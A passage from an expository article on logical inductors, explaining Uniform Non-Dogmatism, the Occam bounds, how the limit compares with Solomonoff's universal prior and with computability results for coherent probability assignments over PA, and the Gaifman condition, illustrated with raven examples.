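A single ε works for the entire list. As far as Garrabrant and colleagues know, Demski was the first to state such a requirement formally, although earlier writers on logical uncertainty had assumed it.

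To apply the theorem to ZFC, let φ_n be the conjunction of its first n axioms. Applying it to each axiom separately would show little, since the coin-toss assignment already gives each one probability 1/2. If ZFC is consistent, there is some ε > 0 such that φ_n has probability at least ε for every n. By countable additivity, the completions in which "∈" satisfies every axiom of ZFC then have total probability at least ε.

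It also follows that the probability of the theory's next axiom, given the first n, tends to 1 as n grows. This probability is P_∞(φ_(n+1)) / P_∞(φ_n), and both terms approach the same positive number. Under the coin-toss assignment, it would remain 1/2 for every n.

The proof uses a family of traders. Trader k buys up to k+1 shares in total, of any sentences on the list, at prices below 1/(k+1) dollars, so it never spends more than 1 dollar. Trader 99, for instance, buys up to 100 shares at prices below 1 cent. Suppose that no ε works for the list. Then for every k, some sentence on the list has a limiting price below half of trader k's maximum price, which is low enough for trader k to complete its purchases even though it buys gradually. Its shares may be spread over many different sentences, but the whole list is consistent with Γ, so on every day there is a surviving world in which all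 the sentences are true. In that world the k+1 shares are worth k+1 dollars, and trader k is at least k dollars ahead.

No member of this family exploits the market by itself, because trader k never owns more than k+1 shares. But a mixture of them does. Take half of each trade made by trader 2, a quarter of each trade made by trader 8, an eighth of each made by trader 24, and in general a fraction 1/2^j of each trade made by trader j × 2^j. The mixture can lose at most

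1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

Trader j × 2^j can gain j × 2^j dollars, so its part of the mixture can gain j dollars, while the other parts together lose at most 1 dollar. The mixture's plausible net worth therefore reaches at least j − 1 dollars for every j, so the mixture exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general lemma that if a market is a logical inductor, no single efficient program can run a family of traders in which, for every k, trader k risks at most 1 dollar and can plausibly gain at least k dollars.

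The sentences on the list have to be consistent with one another as well as with Γ. To see why, suppose the language of PA also has a constant c that appears in no axiom. Each of the sentences "c = 0", "c = 1", "c = 2", … is consistent with PA, but no two of them can both be true. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so they tend to 0, and no positive ε lies below them all. The negations of these sentences are jointly consistent with PA, since c may be a non-standard number. Applying the theorem to the conjunctions of these negations shows that the limit gives a positive probability to c being non-standard.

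### How far from 0 and 1?

The sentences about c also show that no fixed positive minimum probability can hold for every independent sentence. For example, at most 100 of the sentences about c can have a probability of 1% or more. Garrabrant and colleagues instead prove a minimum that depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the sentence.

The measure of brevity is prefix complexity. It is defined using a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, which reads a stream of bits. The prefix complexity of a sentence φ, written κ(φ), is the length of the shortest string at the start of the stream that makes the machine output φ. This can be much smaller than the length of φ. If N is a number with a million digits, all of them 1, a short program can print "c = N". For a typical million-digit number, no method is better than including the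 digits in the program, which takes about 3.3 million bits.

The theorem, called Occam Bounds after the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, is that there is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that

- if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ));
- if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

An independent sentence with a prefix complexity of 20 bits has a probability of at least C × 2^−20, or about 9.5 × 10^−7 × C, and at most 1 minus that amount. For an independent sentence of 40 bits, the guaranteed margin from 0 and 1 shrinks to C × 2^−40, or about 9.1 × 10^−13 × C. Each extra bit halves the margin, so the 20-bit sentence's minimum probability is about a million times the 40-bit sentence's, whatever C is.

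The theorem gives no value for C, which depends on the market and on the choice of universal machine. Replacing one machine by another changes every κ(φ) by at most some fixed number of bits. If that number is 100, C may have to change by a factor of up to 2^100 to compensate. It therefore makes little sense to quote a minimum probability for a single sentence, and the theorem is useful for describing how the minimum falls as complexity rises.

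These bounds do not determine the exact probabilities. The 20-bit sentence could have a probability of 0.001 and the 40-bit sentence a probability of 0.6. Coherence often raises the minimum for a complex sentence. For example, if Γ proves that the 20-bit sentence implies the 40-bit one, the 40-bit sentence is at least as probable as the 20-bit one, so its probability is also at least 0.00000095 × C.

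The conjunctions of ZFC axioms are another example. Only finitely many inputs have any given length, so the complexities in an infinite list of different sentences must grow without bound, and the Occam minimum tends to 0. Yet if ZFC is consistent, Uniform Non-Dogmatism keeps the probabilities of all these conjunctions above a single positive ε. Garrabrant and colleagues note more generally that a claim may be much more probable than its own complexity suggests if it belongs to a simple sequence, which matters when P_∞ predicts sequences of bits.

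The proof of the Occam bounds again uses a family of traders with a dollar each, but each trader divides its dollar among all the sentences of the language. Trader k buys up to k+1 shares of each sentence φ, at prices below 2^(−κ(φ)) / (k+1). It therefore spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ, which for a 20-bit sentence is about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

These sums add up to no more than a dollar. If each bit of the machine's input is chosen by a coin toss, the probability that the tosses begin with the shortest input for φ is 2^(−κ(φ)). The machine stops reading once it has output a sentence, so the same series of tosses cannot begin with the shortest inputs for two different sentences. The probabilities for all the sentences therefore add up to at most 1.

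If no constant C worked, then for every k there would be a sentence that Γ does not refute and whose limiting price is less than half of trader k's maximum price for it. Trader k would end up with k+1 shares of this sentence, which would be worth k+1 dollars in some surviving world. Its other shares cannot have negative value, and it has spent at most 1 dollar, so it would be at least k dollars ahead. The lemma about families of traders shows that this is impossible in a logical inductor. Since C × 2^(−κ(φ)) is always positive, non-dogmatism for single sentences is a special case of this result.

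### Why slow traders are good enough

No program can compute κ(φ) for every sentence, because a short input that has produced nothing so far might still output φ after a very long time. An efficient trader can use an approximation instead. The trader in the proof tries more and more inputs, runs them for longer and longer, and uses the shortest one it has found that outputs φ. Its estimate of 2^(−κ(φ)) is never too high and eventually reaches the true value. While the estimate is too low, the trader may buy fewer shares than it could afford, but it doesn't overspend.

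Delay does not hurt this trader's strategy. If the limiting price of φ is below the level at which the trader would complete its purchases, then from some day on the daily price stays below that level, so the trader can buy whenever its calculations are ready. For example, a trader allowed n² steps on day n can complete a trillion-step calculation on day one million.

The proof of Uniform Non-Dogmatism also relies on waiting. The program that lists the sentences may take a very long time between sentences, so the proof fills the gaps with a trivially true sentence. Each trader considers only one entry of the list per day, and a sentence might come up before its price has fallen. The proof therefore repeats the sentences in the order φ_1, φ_1, φ_2, φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, so that each one comes up infinitely often.

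Speed matters for daily prices. If the market misprices φ_n on day n, a trader who works this out only on day 2^n may find the price already corrected. Provability induction therefore requires an efficient program that writes out the theorems, whereas Uniform Non-Dogmatism requires only a program that lists the sentences at any speed. Uniform Non-Dogmatism still does not apply to the list of all true sentences of arithmetic, for example, because no program can enumerate them.

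Garrabrant and colleagues regard polynomial time as convenient but not essential to their framework. With a stricter time limit, such as n² steps, the criterion would be easier to satisfy and the resulting markets could run faster, but their prices would reflect fewer patterns.

A theorem in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, helps to show that exactly the same limits P_∞ are possible whether the definition uses polynomial-time or exponential-time traders. If we keep only a sufficiently sparse selection of any logical inductor's days, together with the theorems revealed by those days, we get a market that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. This doesn't change the limits of the prices, because every subsequence of a convergent sequence has the same limit. Conversely, a market that no exponential-time trader exploits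 is also safe from polynomial-time traders, since every polynomial-time trader is an exponential-time one.

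## How does the limit compare with Solomonoff's universal prior, and how hard is it to compute?

The Occam bounds guarantee simple sentences more probability than complex ones. Ray Solomonoff built a similar preference for simplicity into the universal prior, an idealised method for predicting bit sequences, published in 1964. The limit P_∞ of a logical inductor also predicts bit sequences. It gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it, and gives some sequences vastly more than the universal prior does. P_∞ is harder to compute in one respect, because a program can approximate the universal prior from below, but its estimates of P_∞ may be too high or too low.

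### The universal semimeasure

The universal semimeasure M gives each string x the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when the machine reads a stream of coin tosses as its program. The machine prints bits one after another and never erases any. If some 10-bit program prints zeros forever, M gives every string of zeros a probability of at least 1/1,024.

M is a semimeasure, a function that may lose probability as strings get longer but never gains any. For example, M(01) can be larger than M(010) + M(011), because the machine may print 01 and then run forever without printing another bit. A measure loses no probability in this way, so M is not quite a probability distribution.

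A computer can approximate M from below by running all programs in parallel. Whenever a program of length ℓ finishes printing x, the computer adds 2^(−ℓ) to its estimate of M(x) (Leike and Hutter 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). The estimate never falls, and it converges to M(x).

M is universal because it dominates every semimeasure ρ that a computer can approximate from below. This means that there is a constant c > 0 such that

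M(x) ≥ c × ρ(x) for every string x.

*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) describes a construction that makes this clear. A program can list all such semimeasures as ρ_0, ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on. Let M be ½ρ_0 + ¼ρ_1 + ⅛ρ_2 + …. M is at least ½ρ_0, at least ¼ρ_1, and so on. A different list or a different universal machine gives a different M, but any two versions dominate each other, so they never differ by more than a constant factor.

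### What a constant factor guarantees

Suppose a predictor Q dominates a source μ with c = 1/1,024. The probability Q gives a whole string is the product of the probabilities it gave the successive bits, and the same holds for μ. So Q's product is at least 1/1,024 of μ's, however many bits arrive.

If μ always produces the same sequence, such as the binary digits of π, then μ gives that sequence probability 1, and Q's product never falls below 1/1,024. Whenever Q gives the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less, the product falls by at least half, so this happens at most ten times. The probability that Q gives to the correct next bit must tend to 1, because otherwise the product would shrink to 0.

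For a random source, Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a similar bound for a relative of Solomonoff's predictor, and the proof here needs only domination. If μ is a computable measure, the expected sum of the squared differences between Q's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most ½ ln(1/c), which is about 3.5 when c = 1/1,024. For that c, the expected number of forecasts over an infinite sequence that miss by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 347. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, describes such rapid convergence to the true probabilities of any computable source as Solomonoff's central result.

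These guarantees require the whole sequence to come from a computable source. Kusum discusses a counterexample by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits depend on M's predictions in a way that no program can compute. M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1, even though the rule for the even bits is simple.

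### Using P_∞ to predict bits

To turn P_∞ into a predictor, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b1, b2, b3, … to the language. Each is a yes-or-no statement that the axioms of Γ never mention, so every pattern of yeses and noes is consistent with Γ. The probability of the string 01101 is then

P_∞(01101) = P_∞(not b1, and b2, and b3, and not b4, and b5).

After the bits 0110, the probability that the next bit is 1 is P_∞(01101) / P_∞(0110). Non-dogmatism ensures the denominator is not 0. By coherence, P_∞(0110) equals P_∞(01100) + P_∞(01101), so P_∞ is a measure and loses no probability as strings get longer.

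Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞ dominates M, meaning that there is a constant C > 0 such that P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every string σ. P_∞ therefore also dominates everything that M dominates, with a smaller constant. For example, if M is at least 1/1,024 of μ on every string, and P_∞ is at least 1/8 of M, then P_∞ is at least 1/8,192 of μ. If μ is a deterministic source, P_∞ could then give the correct bit a probability of ½ or less up to 13 times, compared with up to 10 times for M.

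The Occam bounds alone would give a weaker result. A program that outputs exactly n zeros has to encode n, so the string's prefix complexity grows without bound as n increases, and the Occam lower bound on its probability tends to 0. M assigns all of these strings a probability above a fixed positive number, because the program that prints zeros forever contributes to the probability of each one.

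The proof again uses a family of traders who each risk at most 1 dollar. Each trader keeps track of its spending and stops when the dollar is gone. In the proof of the Occam bounds, the traders divide their dollar among all the strings in advance. These traders cannot, because the values of M for the strings of any one length add up to more than some fixed positive amount, so over all lengths they add up to infinity.

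Trader 99, for example, buys shares of "the bits begin with σ" only when they cost less than 1/200 of its estimate of M(σ), which is never too high. If the machine behind M chose the bits, these shares would pay on average at least 200 dollars per dollar spent. If P_∞ did not dominate M, some string σ would have a limiting price below 1/800 of M(σ), and the trader would keep buying until the average payout reached 100 dollars. Some sequence of bits must pay at least that average. Γ does not constrain the bits, so a world with that sequence remains plausible, and in that world the trader is at least 99 dollars ahead. By the same reasoning, trader k could plausibly gain k dollars for every k, which is impossible in a logical inductor.

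### A kind of sequence that M misses

P_∞ dominates M, but M does not dominate P_∞. For every constant C, there is a string σ with P_∞(σ) > C × M(σ). This follows because the set of completions of PA has positive probability under P_∞ and probability 0 under M.

We can write a completion as a sequence of bits. We list all the sentences of arithmetic as φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, and set the nth bit to 1 if the completion contains φ_n and to 0 if it contains the negation of φ_n.

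P_∞ gives positive probability to the bits b1, b2, b3, … spelling out a completion of PA. A string of bits labels sentences 1 or 0, and PA refutes the string if it proves that the sentences labeled 1 and the negations of those labeled 0 are not all true. A program can list every refuted string by searching through all proofs. For each such string σ, there is a sentence "the bits do not begin with σ". These sentences are jointly consistent with Γ, because Γ leaves the bits free to spell out any completion. As with the axioms of ZFC, Uniform Non-Dogmatism then gives some ε > 0 such that all of them hold together with probability at least ε. When they all hold, the bits spell out a completion of PA.

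M gives the completions of PA a total probability of 0, which means that no program that uses coin tosses has a positive probability of printing one. Bienvenu and Porter credit this result to Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare.

To see why, suppose the machine behind M had a 10% chance of printing a completion. The chance that its first k bits begin some completion is at least 10% and falls towards 10% as k grows, so we can choose k to make this chance at most 12%. Only finitely many k-bit strings begin a completion, so we can write all of them into a program.

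To answer a question about the sentence φ_n, this program simulates the machine on more and more sequences of coin tosses. It counts only outputs that start with one of the listed beginnings and are long enough to include the nth bit. It stops when their total probability reaches 9%, which must happen eventually because the completions alone contribute 10%. It answers "yes" if outputs whose nth bit is 1 make up at least half of this 9%, and "no" otherwise.

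Suppose that φ_n is a theorem and the program answers "no". Then outputs with a total probability of at least 4.5% have the wrong nth bit, so they are not completions. These outputs are part of the 12%, so the completions have at most 7.5%, which contradicts our assumption that they have 10%. The program therefore answers "yes" to every theorem and, by the same reasoning, "no" to every sentence that PA refutes.

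No program can do this. Gödel's methods produce a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to this sentence". If the program answers "no", PA can verify the computation and prove the sentence, so the program has answered "no" to a theorem. If it answers "yes", PA can verify that and refute the sentence, so the program has answered "yes" to a refutable sentence. So the machine cannot have a 10% chance of printing a completion, and the same argument rules out any other positive chance. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same kind of vote on a slightly simpler problem, separating the programs that halt with output 0 from those that halt with output 1.

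It follows that M does not dominate P_∞. The n-bit strings that begin a completion have total probability at least ε under P_∞ for every n, but their total under M tends to 0 as n grows. So no constant multiple of M can stay above P_∞ on all these strings.

Bienvenu and Porter also give a proof, implicit in work by Leonid Levin and Frank Stephan, that for some computable function f, M gives the correct beginnings of length f(k) a total of at most 2^(−k). Since P_∞ gives them a total of at least ε, some string of length f(100) is at least ε × 2^100, or about ε × 10^30, times as probable under P_∞ as under M.

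The proof constructs a program whose outputs contradict the predictions of M. The program sets aside 2^(k+1) inputs on which it has not yet printed anything. It then computes increasingly accurate estimates of M until M gives a total weight of at least 2^(−k) to sequences that agree with all the outputs fixed so far. At that point it takes an unused input and prints the bit to which those sequences give less weight. This makes sequences with at least half of that weight, and so at least 2^(−k−1), wrong. M has a total weight of at most 1, so this can happen at most 2^(k+1) times, and the program never runs out of inputs. After the last time, the weight on correct sequences stays below 2^(−k). The result also holds for completions of PA, because a completion has to be right about every output that a program actually prints.

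### Why M cannot be conditioned on the axioms

A seemingly simpler approach to logical uncertainty would be to use M as a prior over the truth values of φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, and each day discard the strings that contradict the theorems proved so far. The probability of a sentence would then be the share of the remaining weight on strings that make it true.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this fails because the completions have probability 0 under M. As the remaining weight tends to 0, every probability becomes a ratio of two numbers that both tend to 0, and it may never converge. Suppose the strings in which a sentence A is true have a weight of 0.16 and those in which it is false have 0.04, so A has a probability of 80%. If new theorems remove 15/16 of the first group's weight, the weights are 0.01 and 0.04, and the probability drops to 20%. If further theorems remove 15/16 of the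 second group's weight, the weights are 0.01 and 0.0025, and the probability returns to 80%, a cycle that could continue forever.

If P_∞ were the prior, the remaining weight could never fall below ε. Every swing between 80% and 20% removes at least three quarters of the remaining weight, so only finitely many swings could occur. The same argument applies to swings between any two other levels, so the probability of every sentence would converge.

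### From below, or only in the limit

A function is limit-computable if a program can produce, for each input, a sequence of guesses that converges to the function's value, even if no program can compute how far off a guess may be. Computability theorists call such functions Δ2. P_∞ is limit-computable because the daily prices are computable and converge to it.

M is also limit-computable, with the further advantage that its estimates are never too high, so if the current estimate of M(x) is 0.3, then M(x) is at least 0.3. M is still not computable, as Leike and Hutter show in a short proof. If it were, a program could generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of ½ or less. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But the sequence would be computable, so by domination this probability would have to stay above a fixed positive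 number for every t.

The same argument shows that P_∞ is not computable, since it also dominates every computable sequence. Because P_∞ is coherent, a program cannot approximate it from below either. Suppose such a program had reached estimates of 0.31 for Con(PA) and 0.68 for its negation. The two probabilities under P_∞ add up to 1, so P_∞(Con(PA)) would have to lie between 0.31 and 0.32. By waiting for the two estimates to add up to nearly 1, we could compute the probability of any sentence to any precision. This argument does not apply to M because its probabilities for the alternatives add up to less than 1 by an unknown amount.

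We can normalise M by scaling up M(x0) and M(x1) in proportion so that no probability is lost. Leike and Hutter show that the result is a measure and still dominates M, but a program can no longer approximate it from below. They also consider a version of M that leaves out all programs whose output stops. For some universal machines, this version is not even limit-computable.

| | Loses probability as strings grow? | Approximable from below? | Limit-computable? |
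|---|---|---|---|
| M | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M, normalised | No | No | Yes |
| M, without programs whose output stops | No, but the total is below 1 | Not for some machines | Not for some machines |
| P_∞ | No | No | Yes |

M loses its advantage over P_∞ when we use them to make predictions. After 0110, for example, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(01101) / M(0110). The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise as they improve, so the current ratio may be too high or too low. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can approximate these conditional probabilities from below, though they are limit-computable. The conditional probabilities of P_∞ are also limit-computable, since a ratio of convergent guesses converges whenever the denominator's limit is positive.

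### The leftmost-path argument

Mercier and colleagues show that the difficulty does not depend on predicting bit sequences. Three of their theorems concern PA, possibly with extra symbols for empirical facts:

- No program can list the members of a completion of PA, and no program can list the sentences that a completion leaves out.
- Some coherent probability assignments over PA are limit-computable.
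- No coherent probability assignment over PA is computable, or even approximable from one side.

The second half of the first theorem follows from the first half. A completion leaves out a sentence exactly when it contains the sentence's negation, so a list of the sentences it leaves out would yield a list of its members.

For the second theorem, Mercier and colleagues use the Lindenbaum construction, which goes through the sentences in order and adds each one to a collection unless the collection refutes it. A program can imitate this by making provisional choices. On day n, it searches for refutations for n steps and revises its choices when it finds one. The choice about the first sentence eventually stops changing, then the choice about the second, and so on. So the coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to exactly the sentences in the resulting completion is limit-computable, as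 is a weighted average of several such assignments.

The third theorem rests on a procedure that would turn a computable coherent assignment into a computable completion. Picture the possible truth values of φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … as a tree that branches at every sentence:

1. Start with an empty list of sentences, which has probability 1.
2. Take the next sentence φ. The current list has positive probability, so it must still have positive probability after adding either φ or "not φ", because these two probabilities add up to the old one.
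3. Compute both probabilities to more and more decimal places until one of them is clearly above 0, and add that sentence to the list.
4. Return to step 2.

Mercier and colleagues call this a "leftmost-path" construction because it follows a fixed order and takes the first branch with positive probability. A program may be unable to establish that the left branch has probability exactly 0, however many decimal places it computes, but it can safely take whichever branch it first confirms has positive probability.

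The list is consistent with PA at every stage, because a coherent assignment gives probability 0 to anything that PA refutes. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences, so the infinite list is consistent too. The list also settles every sentence, so the program has listed a completion of PA. This contradicts the first theorem, so the assignment cannot be computable. A program cannot approximate the assignment from below or from above either, because the argument about Con(PA) and its negation shows that the assignment would then be computable.

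P_∞ is therefore as easy to compute, on this scale, as any coherent assignment over PA can be.

### Is a limit-computable prior any use?

Mercier and colleagues do not think that limit-computability is good enough. If a prior can be approximated from below, we know at every stage that the probability is no lower than the current estimate. If it is only limit-computable, we never learn how close the current estimate is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that such a prior is as useless to finite beings as one that cannot be defined in arithmetic. They also reject the defence that statisticians often rely on results about infinitely large samples, because statistical methods usually come with some guarantee about how fast they converge.

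They do not cite logical induction, but part of their criticism applies to it. No program can compute a general bound on how long the prices of a logical inductor over PA take to settle, because such a bound would make P_∞ computable.

But that verdict is too strong for logical inductors. Whether a function is limit-computable depends only on its values, while what we can learn at finite stages depends on the guesses that lead to them. Let φ_n be theorems that are quick to write down but take far more than n days to prove, and suppose that "not φ_n" always comes before φ_n in the list used by the Lindenbaum construction. On day n, the procedure may have provisionally accepted "not φ_n" because it has not yet found a refutation, and it may make this mistake for every n. A logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake, because by provability induction its price for φ_n on day n tends to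 1.

A theorem called Persistence of Knowledge extends this to later days. Suppose an efficient program can compute numbers p_n, and the limiting probability of φ_n approaches p_n as n grows. Then for large n, the price of φ_n is close to p_n on day n and on every later day. For such sequences, the market's current price is eventually close to the limiting probability, although we cannot compute when this begins.

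A price can also be informative when it is far from its limit. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of claims, the nth of which says that the digit of π in position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing these digits soon becomes infeasible. Each claim is true or false, so its limiting probability is 1 or 0. But if there is no efficient way to pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 10% as n grows. That is still the right price for someone who has to bet on day n, even though it is off by about 0.9 when the digit is a 7 and about 0.1 when it is not.

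Logical inductors are also calibrated in a certain sense. In an efficiently generated sequence of claims, each of which Γ either proves or refutes, some may have a price of about 80% on the day in question. If there are infinitely many of these and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

The proportion may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the claims in a cluster are true if a certain distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50% is reasonable for each claim. But if the digit for the tenth cluster is even, all billion claims in it are true, and the proportion of true claims among those priced at 50% jumps to at least 90%. A later cluster can push it below 10%. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes close to 50% again and again.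 Another theorem guarantees that the average error tends to 0 if we count only claims spaced far enough apart for an efficient program to work out the answer to each one before the market has to price the next.

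## What is the Gaifman condition, and why would anyone want it?

The Gaifman condition is a requirement on how probable a general claim should be, given the probabilities of its instances. For a claim about the ordinary numbers, it is that

P(for all x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows.

The limit P_∞ of a logical inductor violates this condition, although there are good reasons to want it.

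### An equation and a demand about learning

Gaifman introduced the condition in 1964 for languages that have a name for every object in some collection, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him two years later. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) states it for existence claims. The probability that some x satisfies ψ must be the least upper bound of the probabilities of "ψ(a) or ψ(b) or … or ψ(k)", over all finite lists a, b, …, k of named objects. This is equivalent to the version for universal claims, because "for all x, ψ(x)" is the negation of "some x does not satisfy ψ".

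Coherence already implies one direction of the equation. The universal claim implies its first n instances, so for every n it is at most as probable as their conjunction. The Gaifman condition adds that the conjunction's probability converges to that of the universal claim as n grows.

The right-hand side depends on the probability that the instances are all true together. If each raven is black with probability 99%, independently of the others, then the first 100 are all black with probability 37%, and the first 1,000 with probability 0.004%. This probability tends to 0 as the number of ravens grows, so the condition requires "all ravens are black" to have probability 0, even though each instance is nearly certain.

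Garrabrant and colleagues include a different version, Gaifman inductivity, in a list of seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. It says that the reasoner's belief in a Π1 sentence should approach certainty as the set of instances it has seen grows to include all of them. This condition concerns how the reasoner learns, and a short calculation connects it to the 1964 condition, which is an equation about a single probability assignment.

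Number the ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let U be "all ravens are black", and let E_n be "the first n ravens are black". Since U implies E_n, "U and E_n" is equivalent to U, so

P(U given E_n) = P(U and E_n) / P(E_n) = P(U) / P(E_n).

As the evidence comes in, the numerator stays the same and the denominator falls towards some limit L. The ratio therefore tends to 1 exactly when L = P(U) and P(U) is positive. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* proves this for universal claims in general.

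Suppose a prior gives U, "all ravens are black", a probability of 0.10 and otherwise treats the colour of each raven as a fair coin toss. Then P(E_n), the probability that the first n ravens are black, is 0.10 + 0.90 × 2^(−n), which tends to 0.10. A second prior also gives U a probability of 0.10, but gives 0.06 to the possibility that every numbered raven is black and some unnumbered raven is not. The remaining 0.84 goes to the coin tosses, so P(E_n) tends to 0.16.

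| Black ravens seen | P(E_n), first prior | P(U given E_n), first prior | P(E_n), second prior | P(U given E_n), second prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.182 | 0.580 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.780 | 0.186 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.991 | 0.161 | 0.622 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.99999 | 0.160 | 0.625 |

Under the first prior, the probability of U tends to 0.10/0.10 = 1. Under the second, it can never exceed 0.10/0.16 = 0.625, however many black ravens we observe. The remaining 0.375 stays on the hypothesis that the only exceptions are ravens without numbers.

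The second prior is no worse at predicting the next numbered raven. After ten black ravens, it gives a probability of 99.7% to the eleventh being black, compared with 99.6% under the first prior. Whenever L is positive, P(E_(n+1)) / P(E_n) tends to 1, whether or not the condition holds. Breaking the condition affects a reasoner's confidence in the general claim, but it need not make the reasoner's predictions about individual cases any worse.

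The ratio also shows why P(U) must be positive. A seemingly neutral prior makes all 2^n colour patterns of the first n ravens equally probable. P(E_n) is then 2^(−n), so L and P(U) are both 0. The condition holds for this claim, but after a million black ravens the reasoner still gives the next one a 50% chance of being black and is certain that a non-black raven exists. As *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* points out, a prior has to give general claims like this one positive probability from the start, even if we only want to use it to predict individual ravens.

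For Π1 sentences of arithmetic, the two versions of the condition coincide. If such a sentence is true, PA proves each of its instances, so a coherent assignment over PA already gives E_n probability 1 for every n. Seeing the instances therefore cannot raise the sentence's probability, and the condition requires that probability to be 1, as it does for Con(PA). Mercier and colleagues show that the condition forces a coherent assignment over PA to give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, which is why no logical inductor can satisfy it.

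### Why countable additivity is not enough

Every coherent assignment is countably additive when we treat it as a probability distribution over completions, but this doesn't guarantee the Gaifman condition. Countable additivity implies that L is the probability that a random completion contains every numbered instance. But a completion can contain every numbered instance and also the negation of the universal claim.

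For example, any finite number of the sentences "raven 0 is black", "raven 1 is black" and so on are consistent with "some raven is not black". By compactness, some completion contains all of these sentences as well as "some raven is not black". In any model of that completion, the raven that is not black has a non-standard number.

The completions that contain every numbered instance therefore either contain U or deny it. Those that contain U have total probability P(U), so those that deny it have total probability L − P(U), which is 0.06 for the second raven prior. The Gaifman condition holds exactly when, for every universal claim, the completions that contain all its instances but deny the claim have total probability 0.

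*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* gives an extreme example. The example uses a structure made of the natural numbers and a chain of non-standard numbers that runs on forever in both directions. A property B holds of everything except one number on the chain. A prior that puts all its probability on this structure is coherent and countably additive, but it gives every numbered instance B(0), B(1), B(2), ... probability 1 and "for all x, B(x)" probability 0, so L is 1 and P(U) is 0. This structure has a successor for each number but no addition or multiplication. The same construction works in non-standard models of full PA.

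### When every object has a name

One reason to want the condition is that the unnumbered ravens seem spurious. If the numbers were meant to cover all ravens, "all ravens are black" should mean that raven 0 is black, raven 1 is black, and so on. Mercier and colleagues call this the fixed-domain assumption, under which every world has the same objects and the language has a name for each.

They defend the condition in three ways, even for someone who thinks the universe may contain more objects than any list could hold. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty should remain once every observation in the sequence has been made. A pragmatist may say that inductive logic only has to help us with things we will come across, and these form a sequence. And statisticians define the long-run behaviour of their methods in terms of sequences, so it is unclear how else to study that behaviour.

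Under the fixed-domain assumption, if "some x satisfies ψ" is true in a world, then at least one of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), … is true there. So the set of worlds where the existence claim is true is the union of the sets of worlds where its instances are true. By countable additivity, the probability of the existence claim is therefore the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "ψ(0) or … or ψ(n)". This equality is the Gaifman condition.

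Mercier and colleagues conclude that the fixed-domain assumption and finite additivity together entail the condition, but the argument also needs countable additivity over the worlds with named objects, which those assumptions do not guarantee. Suppose a language has a name for every swan and a predicate "is white", and nothing else. Let W_n be the world in which only swan n is not white. Give a sentence probability 1 if it is true in W_n for all sufficiently large n, and 0 if it is false in W_n for all sufficiently large n. Every sentence gets one or the other, because it names only finitely many swans and cannot distinguish between the worlds in which the exception is a swan it doesn't name. These probabilities are finitely additive, and they give probability 1 to everything that is true in all worlds with named objects. But they violate the condition, because they give probability 1 to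 "some swan is not white" and also to "the first n swans are white" for every n.

Mercier and colleagues attribute the missing step to Gaifman and Snir, but Gaifman and Snir derive countable additivity for probabilities that already satisfy the condition. We get countable additivity if we allow all completions, but then there can be exceptions without names. We can remove these exceptions by allowing only worlds in which every object has a name, but then we have to assume countable additivity separately. Either way, the condition is an extra assumption, though a much more natural one when every object has a name.

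It also depends on which names the language provides. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* considers adding an operator that means "the one x such that". In a structure whose only non-black raven has a non-standard number, "the one raven that is not black" would name that raven and make it one of the instances. A reasoner who observes only ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on will never reach it. The paper therefore leaves the operator out of its language.

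### Convergence to the truth

Gaifman and Snir adopt the fixed-domain assumption. In all their worlds, the objects are the ordinary numbers, and the symbols of arithmetic have their usual meanings. The worlds differ only in empirical matters, such as which ravens are black or which tosses of a coin land heads.

In this setting, the condition determines the probability of every general claim from the probabilities of sentences without "for all" or "there is". One example is the claim that infinitely many tosses of a fair coin land heads, meaning that for every x, some toss after toss x lands heads. The probability of at least one heads in the m tosses after toss x is 1 − 2^(−m), which tends to 1 as m grows. The condition therefore gives "some toss after toss x lands heads" probability 1 for every x, and applying it again gives the whole claim probability 1. Without the condition, a coherent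 assignment could keep the same probabilities for every finite series of tosses but give the claim probability 0, by putting all its weight on completions in which the last heads comes at a non-standard toss.

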